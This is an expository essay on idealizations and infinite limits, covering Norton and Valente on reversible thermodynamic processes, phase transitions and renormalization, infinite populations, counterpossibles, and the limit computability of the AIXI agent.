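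To show that thermodynamics needs no more than this, Norton derives its main results again using only real processes. One is Carnot's result that no engine is more efficient than a reversible one working between the same temperatures. Suppose this limiting efficiency is 40 per cent, but somebody has an engine that is 50 per cent efficient. It takes 100 units of heat from the hot place and produces 50 units of work. Real engines running in reverse come as close as we like to the limit, so we can find one that uses 41 units of work for every 100 units of heat it delivers to the hot place. With 50 units of work, it delivers about 122 units of heat. Together the two engines have moved about 22 units of heat from the cold place to the hot one without outside work, which the second law forbids. The argument requires real engines close to the limit but never a perfectly reversible one.

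### Valente's reply

The philosopher Giovanni Valente disputes this account in *On the Paradox of Reversible Processes in Thermodynamics*. He thinks the paradox disappears once we stop regarding reversible processes as processes. He takes this idea from Tatiana Ehrenfest-Afanassjewa, who in 1956 proposed the name "quasi-process" for a continuous curve of equilibrium states. On this view, the curve is a mathematical object that physicists use to calculate quantities such as changes in entropy, and nothing moves along it. She kept the name "quasi-static process" for a real process that passes through many closely spaced equilibrium states and departs briefly from equilibrium between them.

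Valente also argues that the contradiction in the heat example comes from how Norton takes the limit. Norton holds the heat at 100 units while the temperature difference shrinks. If the heat also shrinks, the limit is a pair of bodies at the same temperature exchanging no heat. This system is consistent, and Norton includes it in the last row of his table. Valente concludes that it meets Norton's condition that an idealization be consistent, although it is not a process.

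He is right about the consistency, but consistency alone doesn't make the pair of bodies useful. Physicists wanted a reversible process in order to describe heat passing while creating almost no entropy, and no heat passes between these bodies. Valente mentions in a footnote that Norton also requires the limit to preserve the crucial properties of the finite systems, but he sets this condition aside because what counts as crucial depends on one's purpose. However, an idealization should be judged by whether it serves its purpose.

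Another objection, from Valente, is that Norton's processes, which come "arbitrarily close" to equilibrium, lack a rigorous basis. Standard thermodynamics represents only equilibrium states, so it has no measure of how far other states are from equilibrium. Norton's definition partly answers this, because it ranks processes by their largest temperature difference or unbalanced force, which other branches of physics define outside equilibrium. Valente also complains that the definition excludes processes that begin and end in equilibrium, as most real processes do.

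Norton's objection to Ehrenfest-Afanassjewa's account, as Valente reports it, is that a quasi-static process could never complete even one of its steps. A warm body in a cooler bath loses heat in proportion to the remaining temperature difference, so the difference shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. Valente replies that the difference soon becomes too small to detect, which is all that Ehrenfest-Afanassjewa's standard of closeness requires. For example, if the difference falls to 1/e of its initial value in one minute, it falls below a thousandth of that value in seven.

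Valente concedes that the two proposals differ little. Both deny that any process changes while remaining in equilibrium, and both use the curve of equilibrium states only to calculate. Norton's version seems better suited to studying limits, because it explains why the calculated values are accurate for slow processes without relying on how sensitive our instruments are. Valente's version has the advantage of making clear that the curve exists and is consistent.

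### Processes at the scale of molecules

Norton makes a stronger claim about very small systems. In *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2013), he argues that random molecular motion prevents reversible processes from running to completion. He is arguing against the theory that a computer built from single molecules could carry out most of its steps while creating almost no entropy. According to that theory, only certain operations must create entropy, such as erasing data, which creates at least k ln 2 (about 0.69k) per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

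The argument rests on a formula that Einstein named Boltzmann's principle. If an isolated system can wander between an initial state with entropy S₁ and a final state with entropy S₂, the probabilities of finding it in each satisfy

P₂/P₁ = e^((S₂ − S₁)/k)

In a reversible process, the total entropy is the same at every stage, so the exponent is zero and the system is as likely to be at the start as at the end. Making the end 20 times as likely as the start requires creating about 3k of entropy. Creating 25k raises the odds to about 72 billion to 1. Both amounts are negligible for a litre of gas, whose entropy is of the order of 10²² k or more, but they are large for a single molecule.

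*Thermodynamically reversible processes in statistical physics* (Norton, 2017) illustrates the difference with a gas that supports a weighted piston. For a litre of gas at atmospheric pressure and 25 degrees Celsius, the piston weighs about 103 kilograms, and random motion shifts it by around 4 × 10⁻²⁴ metres, far less than the width of an atom. A piston light enough for one molecule to support jumps over distances as large as the space the gas occupies.

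Making the piston lighter favours expansion, but not by much for a single molecule. Norton calculates that even with almost all the weight removed, the odds in favour of the expanded state cannot exceed (V₂/V₁)ⁿ, where V₁ and V₂ are the initial and final volumes and n is the number of molecules. If the volume doubles, the odds are at best 2 to 1 for one molecule and about 1,000 to 1 for ten. He concludes that reversible processes cannot be realized at molecular scale, even approximately. As the driving force shrinks, the process becomes no more likely to be at its end than at its beginning, so the series loses the property of completing a change, which the reversible process was meant to have.

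One objection is that Norton asks for more than physicists usually do. He acknowledges that standard treatments suppose an external agent slowly changes some variable, such as the volume of the gas, and ignore what happens inside the agent. On that assumption, someone can expand a one-molecule gas as gently as they like, and the work averaged over many repetitions approaches the reversible value. Norton replies that the agent is also a physical device subject to random motion, so the entropy it creates has to be counted. This seems right for a claim about a complete machine, but it does not show that the gas itself fails to behave almost reversibly when something larger controls it.

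One could also object that the entropy is required for each independently driven step, not for each molecule. One large piston could in principle compress a million one-molecule gases together, and 25k of entropy would then make completion nearly certain for all of them, or 0.000025k each. The molecules in the litre of gas already share the entropy in this way. Norton's result therefore counts most against designs in which each molecular part has to move by itself.

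### A test for limits

These cases suggest a test. Before applying it, one has to choose a series of systems, a property to follow along it, and the class of systems that could count as its limit. There are then three questions, in this order:

1. Does the property approach a definite value along the series? If it does not, as with the colour of the point (1/3, 2/5), the series supplies neither an approximation nor an idealization for that property.
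2. Is there a limit system, with a consistent description, among the candidates? If there is none, as with the growing spheres, the limiting value may still be a good approximation, but nobody should attribute it to an imaginary system.
3. Does the limit system have the limiting value? If it does not, as with the ellipsoid, one should keep the value and avoid drawing conclusions about the property from the limit system.

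A series that passes all three has a benign idealization for the chosen property, but it may not for another property of the same systems. In the example of heat passing between two bodies, the entropy created approaches zero as their temperatures get closer, and bodies at the same temperature create none, so the series passes the test for entropy. It fails for heat, because 100 units pass between the bodies in every system in the series, but none pass when the temperatures are equal.

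## Whether science needs systems that cannot exist

When a limiting value disagrees with the system at the limit, Norton recommends keeping the value and discarding the system. Some physicists and philosophers doubt that science can always do this, because they think certain explanations need the limit system itself. Their main example is the phase transition, an abrupt change such as boiling, freezing or the reversal of a magnet.

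### Why a finite magnet has no sharp transition

Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of matter from the behaviour of its particles. In its simplest model of a magnet, N spins each point up (+1) or down (−1), and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins point the same way and when spins point along an applied field. An arrangement of the spins with energy H has a probability proportional to e^(−H/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The sum of e^(−H/kT) over all arrangements is the partition function, Z. Physicists calculate the magnet's measurable properties by differentiating the logarithm of Z.

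*Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (Batterman 2004) explains why a finite system cannot have a phase transition as thermodynamics defines one, which is a jump or corner in the free energy or its derivatives. A magnet with N two-state spins has 2^N arrangements, so its partition function Z is a finite sum of positive exponentials. Each exponential is analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it exactly near any point, and so are their sum and its logarithm. The free energy is calculated from that logarithm, so neither it nor its derivatives can have a jump or corner. The same problem arises for water boiling in a kettle, which by this definition is not a phase transition because the kettle holds finitely many molecules.

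A very simple magnet shows where the jump comes from. Suppose that all N spins always point the same way, and let h be the applied field, in suitable units. Only two arrangements remain, which give

Z = e^(Nh) + e^(−Nh)

average spin = tanh(Nh)

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

| Field h | 1 spin | 100 spins | 10,000 spins | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.010 | −0.762 | −1.000 | −1 |
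| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 1 |

The slope at zero field equals N. With 10²³ spins, nearly all of the reversal happens while h changes by about 10⁻²³. No instrument could distinguish this from a jump, but a real jump occurs only in the limit. The logarithm of Z, divided by N, likewise approaches |h|, which has a corner at zero. In more realistic models, the spins influence only their neighbours and line up in this way only below a critical temperature.

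### The case for the infinite system

The physicist Leo Kadanoff concluded that "no phase transitions occur in systems with a finite number of degrees of freedom". The mathematical physicist David Ruelle, whom Norton quotes, also calls the infinite system necessary, because only infinite systems have sharp transitions. Physicists took some time to agree on this. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, recalls that Hendrik Kramers put the matter to a vote at a 1937 meeting.

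The philosopher Craig Callender objects that this takes thermodynamics too seriously. There are good practical reasons to represent boiling as a jump in thermodynamics, but physicists need not define it that way in statistical mechanics. If a kettle holds finitely many molecules, a proof about infinitely many does not explain why it boils. Batterman replies that understanding finite systems requires infinite ones, a proposal he himself calls "manifestly outlandish".

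His best evidence comes from the critical point, the temperature T_c at which a magnet loses its magnetization. Just below T_c, the magnetization is proportional to |t|^β, where t = (T − T_c)/T_c. An older theory, in which each spin responds only to the average of all the others, gives β = 1/2, but the measured value is about 0.325. When t shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the older theory predicts that the magnetization falls by a factor of 32, but it falls by a factor of about 9. The theory fails because it leaves out fluctuations. Spins fluctuate together over a distance called the correlation length, which grows without bound as the temperature approaches T_c.

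Chemically different substances also share the same exponents, which is called universality. More molecular detail about one substance would not explain why it behaves like the others. Physicists explain universality by renormalization. They replace each block of neighbouring spins with a single spin and work out how strongly the new spins must interact for the whole magnet to behave as before.

For a square grid of spins, a crude version of the method due to Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff halves the number of spins along each side. If K is the strength of the interaction divided by kT, the new strength is

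K′ = ½ ln cosh(4K)

Starting from 0.30, K falls to 0.297, then 0.292, and eventually to zero, where the spins don't affect one another. Starting from 0.31, it rises to 0.314 and keeps rising, as in a magnet whose spins all line up. The rule leaves K unchanged at a fixed point between these values, at about 0.305. Near the fixed point, each step multiplies the distance from it by 1.68 and halves the correlation length, measured in spacings between spins. Since 1.68 to the power 1.34 is 2, the correlation length must vary as that distance to the power −1.34. The exact exponent for this grid is −1, so the method is rough, but it shows how universality arises. The exponent depends only on the slope of the rule at the fixed point, and magnets that differ in their details can approach the same fixed point.

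Batterman's argument is hardest to answer when it concerns fixed points. Each renormalization step halves the correlation length, but a fixed point is unchanged by the step, so its correlation length must be zero or infinite. At the critical fixed point it is infinite, which is impossible in a finite magnet. A finite magnet also allows only a limited number of steps, since combining 10²³ spins eight at a time leaves only one after about 25 steps. Batterman (2017), in *Philosophical Implications of Kadanoff’s Work on the Renormalization Group*, challenges those who call the infinite limit a convenience to explain how they would find a fixed point, however laboriously, without infinitely many iterations.

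### Norton's reply

Norton thinks that this argument confuses taking a limit with describing an infinite system. He illustrates the difference with an imaginary particle of type n, which produces the potential

f(x) = (x/L)^(2n)

where n is a finite whole number. Each of these functions is analytic. At x = 0.9L, the potential is 0.81 for n = 1, 0.12 for n = 10 and less than a billionth for n = 100. At x = 1.1L, it grows from 1.21 to 6.7 and then to about 190 million. In the limit, it is zero inside L, 1 at L and infinite outside, like a well with vertical walls. This function has a jump, but Norton obtained it without considering a particle of infinite type. For n = 10²³, it is an excellent description of the potential except extremely close to L.

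Norton argues that renormalization works in the same way. When physicists replace blocks of spins with single spins, they require the partition function to stay the same. For infinitely many spins the partition function is zero or infinite, so this requirement no longer determines the new interaction. The method can therefore only relate finite systems to one another. Physicists add critical points as limit points to complete a diagram, and the critical exponents come from the finite systems near them.

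The rule for K partly supports him. Solving K = ½ ln cosh(4K) gives the fixed point without an infinite series of steps. A magnet exactly at the fixed point would have to be infinite, but the exponent describes how the correlation length grows as magnets approach it. Batterman's own position may be close to this. According to *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021), he wrote in 2017 that explaining finite systems requires mathematical infinities but no infinite real systems. He still maintained that, as far as he knew, finding a fixed point requires an infinite system in the theory.

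Norton also offers a general argument that the infinite system is dispensable:

1. To introduce a limit system, physicists first follow a property through ever larger finite systems and find its limiting value.
2. This value is already a good description of a large finite system.
3. If the infinite system has the same value, it adds no information about the real one.
4. If it has a different value, it misleads.

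Norton says that physicists studying phase transitions do not usually check whether the values agree. They have reason to check, since infinite systems can behave as strangely as the chain of springs that starts moving by itself.

Norton's argument is weakest at its first step. Mathematicians sometimes study an infinite system directly because it has no edges and its equations are easier to solve, and they may learn a value from it before anyone can calculate that value for finite systems. But before applying the value to a real magnet, they need a separate proof that large finite systems come close to it. Norton's argument therefore shows that an infinite system cannot by itself justify a conclusion about a finite one, though studying it may be the best way to discover such a conclusion.

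Norton adds that if experiments established a true discontinuity in boiling water, they would refute the theory that water consists of finitely many molecules. Experiments instead support the theory. The physicist Michael Fisher, whom Norton quotes, notes that small samples show rounded transitions rather than sharp ones.

### What happens before the limit

Butterfield grants that physicists may need the limit to deduce a sharp transition, but he denies that this makes the infinite system physically real. His reason is that a weaker form of the same behaviour already occurs in large finite systems. In the table above, the magnetization jumps only in the limit, but it rises more steeply as N grows. Finite magnets therefore approach the limit gradually, which removes the apparent mystery. Butterfield concludes that using an infinite limit needs no justification beyond mathematical convenience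 and agreement with experiment.

He also discusses a case that has a limiting value but no infinite system, a roulette wheel divided into N equal arcs, alternately red and black. The croupier's habits may favour some parts of the wheel, but if the bias varies smoothly, neighbouring arcs have almost equal chances. Henri Poincaré proved that the probability of red approaches one half as N grows. Red comes up about half the time on a wheel with many arcs, although no wheel with infinitely many arcs has a probability of one half for red.

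Butterfield adopts a definition from Paul Mainwood that lets finite systems, such as a kettle of boiling water, undergo phase transitions. A finite system undergoes one if the logarithm of its partition function, suitably scaled, develops a jump or corner in the limit as the number of components, N, goes to infinity. One can add that N must be large, so that a square of four spins does not count. The threshold for "large" is vague, as is the word "boil". Menon and Callender, in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, consider other definitions for finite systems.

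The infinite-size limit can also be a worse guide to some systems than to others. As a magnet nears its critical point, its correlation length becomes comparable to the size of the sample. Peaks that seemed to grow without bound then turn out to be finite, and a thin film starts to behave like a two-dimensional material rather than a three-dimensional one. Physicists call this cross-over, and a model that is infinite in every direction would not show it.

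In *Had We But World Enough, and Time* (2018), Patricia Palacios makes the requirement stricter by asking that the limiting behaviour appear at values that real systems reach. Phase transitions meet this condition, because 10²³ particles are enough, and she argues that they are compatible with deriving thermodynamics from statistical mechanics. She finds it harder to justify the limit of infinite time, which physicists use to explain why gases settle into equilibrium, because even where the behaviour appears after a finite time, that time may be far longer than any realistic one.

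John Earman states a related principle in *Curie's Principle and Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (2004), that an effect is not a genuine physical effect if it disappears when the idealization is removed. For a magnet, the principle rules out the jump but not the steep rise, which every large magnet has. If "phase transition" means a mathematical jump, Earman's principle implies that there are none in nature. Butterfield's weaker description of the effect avoids this conclusion without changing the principle.

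### Infinite populations

In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens examines whether infinite limits follow the same rules as frictionless planes. Scientists make a simple idealization by setting a parameter, such as air resistance, to zero, and the equations still work. They can only take a limit in an asymptotic idealization, because the equations break down at the extreme value.

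His example comes from population genetics. Suppose that each member of the next generation has variant A of a trait with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The proportion with variant A typically differs from 60 per cent by about 15 percentage points in a population of 10, about 1.5 in a population of 1,000, and about 0.05 in a population of a million. Biologists call this random variation genetic drift, and they often remove it by assuming that the population is infinite.

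However, an infinite population has no definite proportion of As. If it contains infinitely many As and infinitely many Bs, one can list them alternately, which suggests a proportion of one half, or list two As for every B, which suggests two thirds. The infinite population in the Hawk-Dove game has the same problem. The fraction V/C is a limit of fractions in finite populations, and an infinite population has such a fraction only if someone specifies an order for its members.

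Strevens proposes that biologists are using a legitimate method, which he calls asymptotic extrapolation. They take a model for a fixed population size and remove every reference to the size, keeping only the rules for how proportions change. They repeat this for larger and larger populations and find the rules that the models approach. The result is a model without drift, which by convention represents an infinite population, although nothing in it is infinite. He thinks the convention is useful because scientists can set something to zero or infinity to show each other that it is irrelevant to the explanation. For instance, drift is irrelevant to why the sickle-cell gene persists where malaria is common, which is that one copy of the gene protects against malaria, even though two copies cause disease.

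Norton would call the model without drift an approximation, since it refers to no infinite population. Strevens objects that biologists use the model to explain evolution, not just to calculate. Their disagreement about explanation is real but makes little difference to what one may infer, because everything in the model comes from finite populations.

Strevens also requires scientists to specify what it means for models to become similar. In the wave theory of light, a single-colour rainbow has extra bands beneath it. As the wavelength shrinks, the bands become narrower and more numerous, but they do not fade. The brightness approaches the simpler ray theory's prediction only when averaged over small intervals. The limit therefore approximates the rainbow's general shape well but not its bands.

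### Conditionals about the impossible

An infinite magnet has a consistent description, even if nobody could build one. Scientists sometimes also reason from suppositions that could not have been true, using conditionals that philosophers call counterpossibles. On the standard account of such reasoning, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible situations most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, so nothing can make the conditional false. "If seven were even, the Moon would be larger" and "if seven were even, the Moon would not be larger" are then both true.

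Matthias Jenny, in *Counterpossibles in Science* (2018), argues that the theory of computation needs counterpossibles that are not trivial. Just as no algorithm can decide which programs stop, none can decide which formulas of elementary logic are valid, meaning true under every interpretation. Jenny compares two conditionals:

- If an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could decide which programs stop.
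- If an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could decide every statement of arithmetic.

On the standard account, both are true. The first does seem true, because for any program one can write a formula that is valid exactly when the program stops. But the second seems false, because even a program that could look up whether any formula is valid could not decide all of arithmetic.

The examples in Peter Tan's *Counterpossible Non-Vacuity in Scientific Practice* (2019) come from physical science. Chemists say that diamond would conduct electricity better if its atoms were not covalently bonded, though arguably nothing without those bonds would be diamond. Engineers calculate how water would flow if it were a continuous fluid, though water by its nature consists of molecules. In *Calculus and Counterpossibles in Science* (2021), Brian McLoone points to ecological models that let the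 number of rabbits vary continuously, when it can only be a whole number.

Defenders of the standard account can restate many of these claims. Chemists may be comparing diamond with other possible forms of carbon, and ecologists may mean only that a smooth curve approximates the number of rabbits. Both of Jenny's conditionals can be restated as ordinary mathematics using Turing's idea of an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers. A program with an oracle for validity can decide which programs stop, but it cannot decide all of arithmetic. Jenny replies that the theory could not have developed without the counterpossibles. That may be right as history, but mathematicians now prove the oracle version.

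Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the standard account, attributes our contrary intuitions to a rule of thumb. In *Counterpossibles* (2018), he argues that people who accept "if A, then C" automatically reject "if A, then not C". The rule works when A is possible but fails when A is impossible. Proofs by contradiction need both conditionals to be true. For example, to show that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive two incompatible conclusions.

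He also argues that one impossible supposition implies others. If 5 + 7 were 13, then subtracting one from both sides repeatedly would make 0 equal to 1, and someone who had answered no questions correctly would have answered one correctly. Opponents can reject some of these steps, usually by allowing impossible situations in which ordinary arithmetic fails. They then have to explain which steps remain valid, and give a reason for their rule other than that it produces the answers they want.

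### Which inferences are safe

Both sides of these disputes can still agree on much of what one may conclude from an infinite limit. Batterman accepts that kettles contain finitely many molecules, so he and Norton can both require that a conclusion about a real kettle also hold, at least approximately, for large finite systems. Palacios's condition and the example of cross-over show that the property being studied must also be close to its limiting value at the relevant sizes, times and temperatures, which convergence alone does not guarantee.

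Earman's principle then allows us to infer from the infinite magnet that a real magnet's magnetization reverses over a very narrow range of fields, but not that it jumps. Norton would reach this conclusion directly from finite magnets. Strevens could reach it from an idealized model, provided he had obtained the model from finite ones.

Impossible suppositions need more care, because people can also derive nonsense from them. Jenny's first conditional is useful because its proof uses the supposed algorithm only to answer questions, and never combines it with the proof that no such algorithm exists. Williamson can accept the result as a theorem about oracles, and Jenny can accept that theorem as the reason the conditional is true. If nobody can restate a counterpossible this way, or specify which steps its proof may use, both sides have reason not to rely on it.

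## AIXI and how closely computable agents can approach it

AIXI is uncomputable, but it could still be a benign idealization if computable agents can approach it. Whether they can approximate the reward AIXI expects is a separate question from whether they can approximate its choice of action.

### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter first described AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. At each step, AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. An environment is anything that fixes the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. It could be a maze, a card game or a stock market. Hutter assumes only that some program can generate the environment's behaviour.

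AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it begins by giving every environment in this class a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one millionth. These weights form the universal prior. They depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to write the programs.

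The agent averages the predictions of all these environments. Writing ν for an environment and "percepts" for observations and rewards, the mixture ξ is

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts | actions)

with the sum running over all environments. Bayes' rule then shifts the weights as evidence arrives, so that environments which predicted the evidence badly lose influence. Ray Solomonoff proposed the same method in 1964 for predicting sequences that no agent can affect, and it is now called Solomonoff induction.

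The mixture makes few mistakes. If the true environment has a K-bit program, the expected squared errors of the mixture's predictions sum to at most K ln 2 over all future steps. For a 100-bit environment, the total is at most 69. Giving two outcomes even odds when one is certain adds 1/2 to this total, so predictions that bad can occur at most 138 times, however long the agent runs. The bound covers only predictions about the results of actions the agent takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that some universal priors prevent AIXI from ever converging on the best behaviour.

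Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice in one line:

next action = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₙ) Σ(oₙrₙ) [rₜ + … + rₙ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over: actions a, observations o with rewards r, or programs q. The present step is t, the last step the agent considers is n, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The final sum includes only programs that print exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₙrₙ when given the actions a₁ to aₙ.

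The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each possible future, it adds up the weights of all the programs that agree with both the past and that future, then multiplies the result by the total reward in that future. For each possible last action, it adds these products over everything the environment might return, and it keeps the action with the largest sum. It works backwards to the present in the same way, adding over the environment's possible responses and maximizing over the agent's possible actions. AIXI thus takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose well later and that shorter programs are more probable.

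A small example shows why the sums and maxima alternate. Suppose an agent can open a left or a right box at each of two steps, and only two programs are consistent with its experience. A 3-bit program puts a reward of 1 in the left box every time, and a 4-bit program puts it in the right box. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. If the agent opens the left box first and finds the reward, it opens the left box again and earns 2. If it finds nothing, it switches and earns 1. The expected total is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1, or 5/3. Starting on the right gives 4/3, and so does a fixed plan to open the left box twice. AIXI therefore starts on the left, and its calculation includes the benefit of what it will learn from the first box.

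If there is no last step, we multiply the reward at step k by a discount, such as 0.99^k, to keep the total finite. The value of an action is then the expected total of these discounted rewards, which we can again scale to lie between 0 and 1.

### A ladder of uncomputability

AIXI is uncomputable, but uncomputable quantities differ in how much a program can find out about them. Logicians arrange quantities in levels, called the arithmetical hierarchy. The lowest level contains the computable quantities, which a program can calculate to any requested accuracy in finite time.

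The next important level contains the limit computable quantities. A program for such a quantity gives a series of answers that converges to the right one, and it can be interrupted at any time for its latest answer. One example is whether a given program ever stops. A second program can run the first and answer "no" until it stops and "yes" from then on. This answer changes at most once and is eventually right for every program, but even after a year of "no", there is in general no way to tell whether it will change.

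Some questions are beyond even this, such as whether a program prints infinitely many symbols. A long pause may mean that the program has printed its last symbol or only that the next one takes a long time, and no program that revises its guesses converges to the truth in every case. To answer such questions in the limit, a program would need a halting oracle, which reports whether any given program stops.

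Solomonoff induction is limit computable in its usual form. A program can run all other programs side by side and add 2^(−ℓ) to a string's total whenever a program of length ℓ prints it. These totals only rise, but a prediction is a ratio of two totals, so it can rise or fall. If the programs found so far give a total of 0.03 to the observed string followed by a 1, and 0.01 to the string followed by a 0, the estimated probability of a 1 is 75 per cent. If a 4-bit program then prints the string followed by a 0, it adds 1/16 to the second total and the estimate drops to 29 per cent. Such revisions eventually become negligible because the totals cannot rise above 1.

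Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, demand that "any ideal model must at least be limit computable". They reason that an ideal which ordinary programs cannot approximate is of no use to people who build agents. The demand is modest, since a limit computable agent may still need more time than the universe will last. It also requires only that the approximations converge, not that anyone can tell how close they are to the limit.

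### Why no program computes AIXI

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not computable, whatever the reference machine. The proof uses an environment that rewards only agents that deviate from AIXI's policy.

1. Suppose that a program computes AIXI's policy. One can then write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. It pays nothing as long as the agent's actions match the program's, and pays 1 at every step from the first mismatch on.
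2. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight w above zero.
3. Place AIXI in it. AIXI follows its own policy and receives nothing. Since it learns to predict what happens along the path it takes, the reward it expects from continuing falls toward zero.
4. The environment has predicted every percept with certainty, so its share of the mixture never falls below w. In that environment, deviating would earn the maximum forever. Deviating is therefore always worth at least w.
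5. At some step, continuing is worth less than w and deviating is worth at least w. AIXI must then deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it follows its own policy.

The weight w may be tiny. For a 200-bit environment it is 2^(−200), or about 6 × 10^(−61). The argument still works because w is fixed, while the expected reward from continuing falls below any fixed number. The contradiction arises only if some program can compute AIXI's policy. If no program can, the environment is not in the class AIXI considers, and AIXI's definition remains consistent.

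### Ties between actions and histories that end

AIXI as Hutter originally defined it, with an unlimited future, is not even limit computable in general. Leike and Hutter give two reasons.

The first is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Suppose that going left and going right are both worth 0.5. A program that estimates these values might rank left higher at one stage and right higher at the next, and keep switching forever as both estimates approach 0.5. Either action would do, but a program that always picks the one with the higher current estimate would never settle on one. A rule such as "go left if there is a tie" does not help, because no finite number of estimates can show that two values are equal rather than extremely close.

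The second reason is how Hutter defined value. An environment's program can stop printing, after which the agent receives no more percepts. Leike and Hutter informally call this the environment ending. Hutter's definition, which they call iterative, multiplies the total reward in each history of length n by the probability of that whole history, adds up the results and lets n grow. If the environment may end, this definition counts only rewards from histories in which it never does.

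Leike and Hutter show with an example how badly this can go. An agent has two possible first actions:

- Action α earns a reward of 1, and then the environment ends.
- Action β earns a small reward ε, and then the environment continues forever with no further rewards.

For α, there are no histories of length 2 or more, so the sum is zero for every n ≥ 2 and the limit is zero. For β, there is one history of each length, with probability 1 and a total reward of ε, so the limit is ε (ignoring the first-step discount, which is the same for both). An agent that maximizes iterative value therefore chooses β. If ε is 0.001, it gives up 99.9% of the reward it could have had. According to Leike and Hutter, Hutter adapted this definition from methods for searching game trees, and it causes problems only because environments can end.

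It also makes the calculation harder, because applying the definition requires knowing which programs keep printing forever, and limit computation cannot determine that.

### The repair

Leike and Hutter replace the iterative value with a recursive one. The value of an action is the reward at the next step plus the value of what follows, each weighted by its probability. A reward at step k is therefore weighted by the probability of reaching step k, whatever happens afterwards. In the example, α is worth 1 and β is worth ε, so the agent chooses α.

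The recursive value is limit computable because it is the ratio of two totals that each rise toward a limit, as the totals for Solomonoff induction do. One is a total of rewards, which can only grow when a program looks further ahead or runs the candidate environments for longer, because rewards are never negative.

Ties are still a problem, which Leike and Hutter handle by requiring only a nearly optimal policy. They call a policy ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best achievable value after every possible history. (This ε is a margin of error, not the reward in the example.) A program can find such a policy in the limit by keeping its current choice of action until the estimate for another action is ahead by more than a small margin. Since the estimates converge, it changes its choice only finitely often. The margins have to shrink from one step of the agent's life to the next so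 that the losses add up to less than ε.

The results for different versions of the problem are as follows, with "one level up" meaning limit computable by a program that can consult a halting oracle:

| Agent | Always the best action | Always within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with recursive value | at most one level up | limit computable |
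| AIXI with iterative value and an unlimited future | at most two levels up | at most one level up |

Ties cause difficulty even for an agent that knows its environment exactly. The entries are upper bounds, and the matching lower bounds are weaker. Leike and Hutter prove that, for AIXI with iterative value, even an ε-optimal policy is not limit computable on some reference machines. They also prove that exact AIXI with recursive value is uncomputable, but their results leave open whether it is limit computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly states only that AIXI without the ε "may be" one level up.

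Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that the policy remains limit computable even if ε shrinks toward zero over the agent's life, at any computable rate. The thesis also describes a limit computable agent that explores more than AIXI does. If the discounts satisfy certain conditions, this agent's value averaged over time approaches the best possible in every computable environment, a guarantee that AIXI lacks.

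### The missing error bound

Someone who runs Leike and Hutter's approximation gets better and better answers but never learns how good they are. By contrast, a physicist who ignores friction on a slope can calculate the resulting error from the friction coefficient and the angle.

Better mathematics will not supply a similar estimate for AIXI. Suppose a program could bound the error in the estimated values at each stage, with bounds that shrink to zero as the computation continues. We could then build a computable agent that, before each action, computes until the bound is small enough, and accepts a smaller loss at each step than at the last. The reward it could still gain by switching to AIXI's policy would shrink toward zero over its life. But we could also construct an environment that gives reward only for deviating from this agent's policy. As in Leike and Hutter's proof, the expected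 reward from following the policy would fall toward zero, while deviating would remain worth at least w. The possible gain from switching would therefore not shrink to zero, so no program can compute such bounds.

The error still has a computable bound in some cases, such as a known environment that never ends, where discounting makes the distant future negligible. But the weight that AIXI gives to programs that have not yet printed anything cannot be calculated.

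### Value and policy under the three-step test

We can now apply the earlier test for limits to a series of agents in which the nth agent acts on the estimates that the approximating program has reached by stage n. The first property to check is value. After any given history, the estimated value of each action approaches a number. AIXI has a consistent description, and it assigns the action that same number. The agents' expected reward also approaches AIXI's, because with discounting only finitely many later histories matter to any given accuracy. AIXI therefore passes all three steps for value under the recursive definition. Under the iterative definition it can fail the first step, because on some reference machines no program's estimates converge to the right values.

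This agrees with a claim in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on very capable AI that treats AIXI as the upper bound of a measure of intelligence. According to the report, algorithms that approximate AIXI are still impractical, but they suggest that scores on the measure can in principle keep rising with more computation and data.

Computable approximations approach AIXI's value at each fixed history, but not uniformly over all histories. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine for which no computable policy comes within 1/9 of the best value after every history. They give a weight of one half to an environment where the agent faces a numbered question about whether some program halts. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives 1 forever if the program halts and 0 if it does not. The rest of the mixture has too little weight to offset this difference, so a wrong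 choice lowers the value by at least 1/8. An agent that always chose correctly would solve the halting problem, which no computable agent can do. Later stages of the approximation are correct on more of these questions, but no stage is correct on all of them. Similarly, as the air gets thinner, a falling body's speed approaches gt at each fixed moment but not uniformly over the whole fall.

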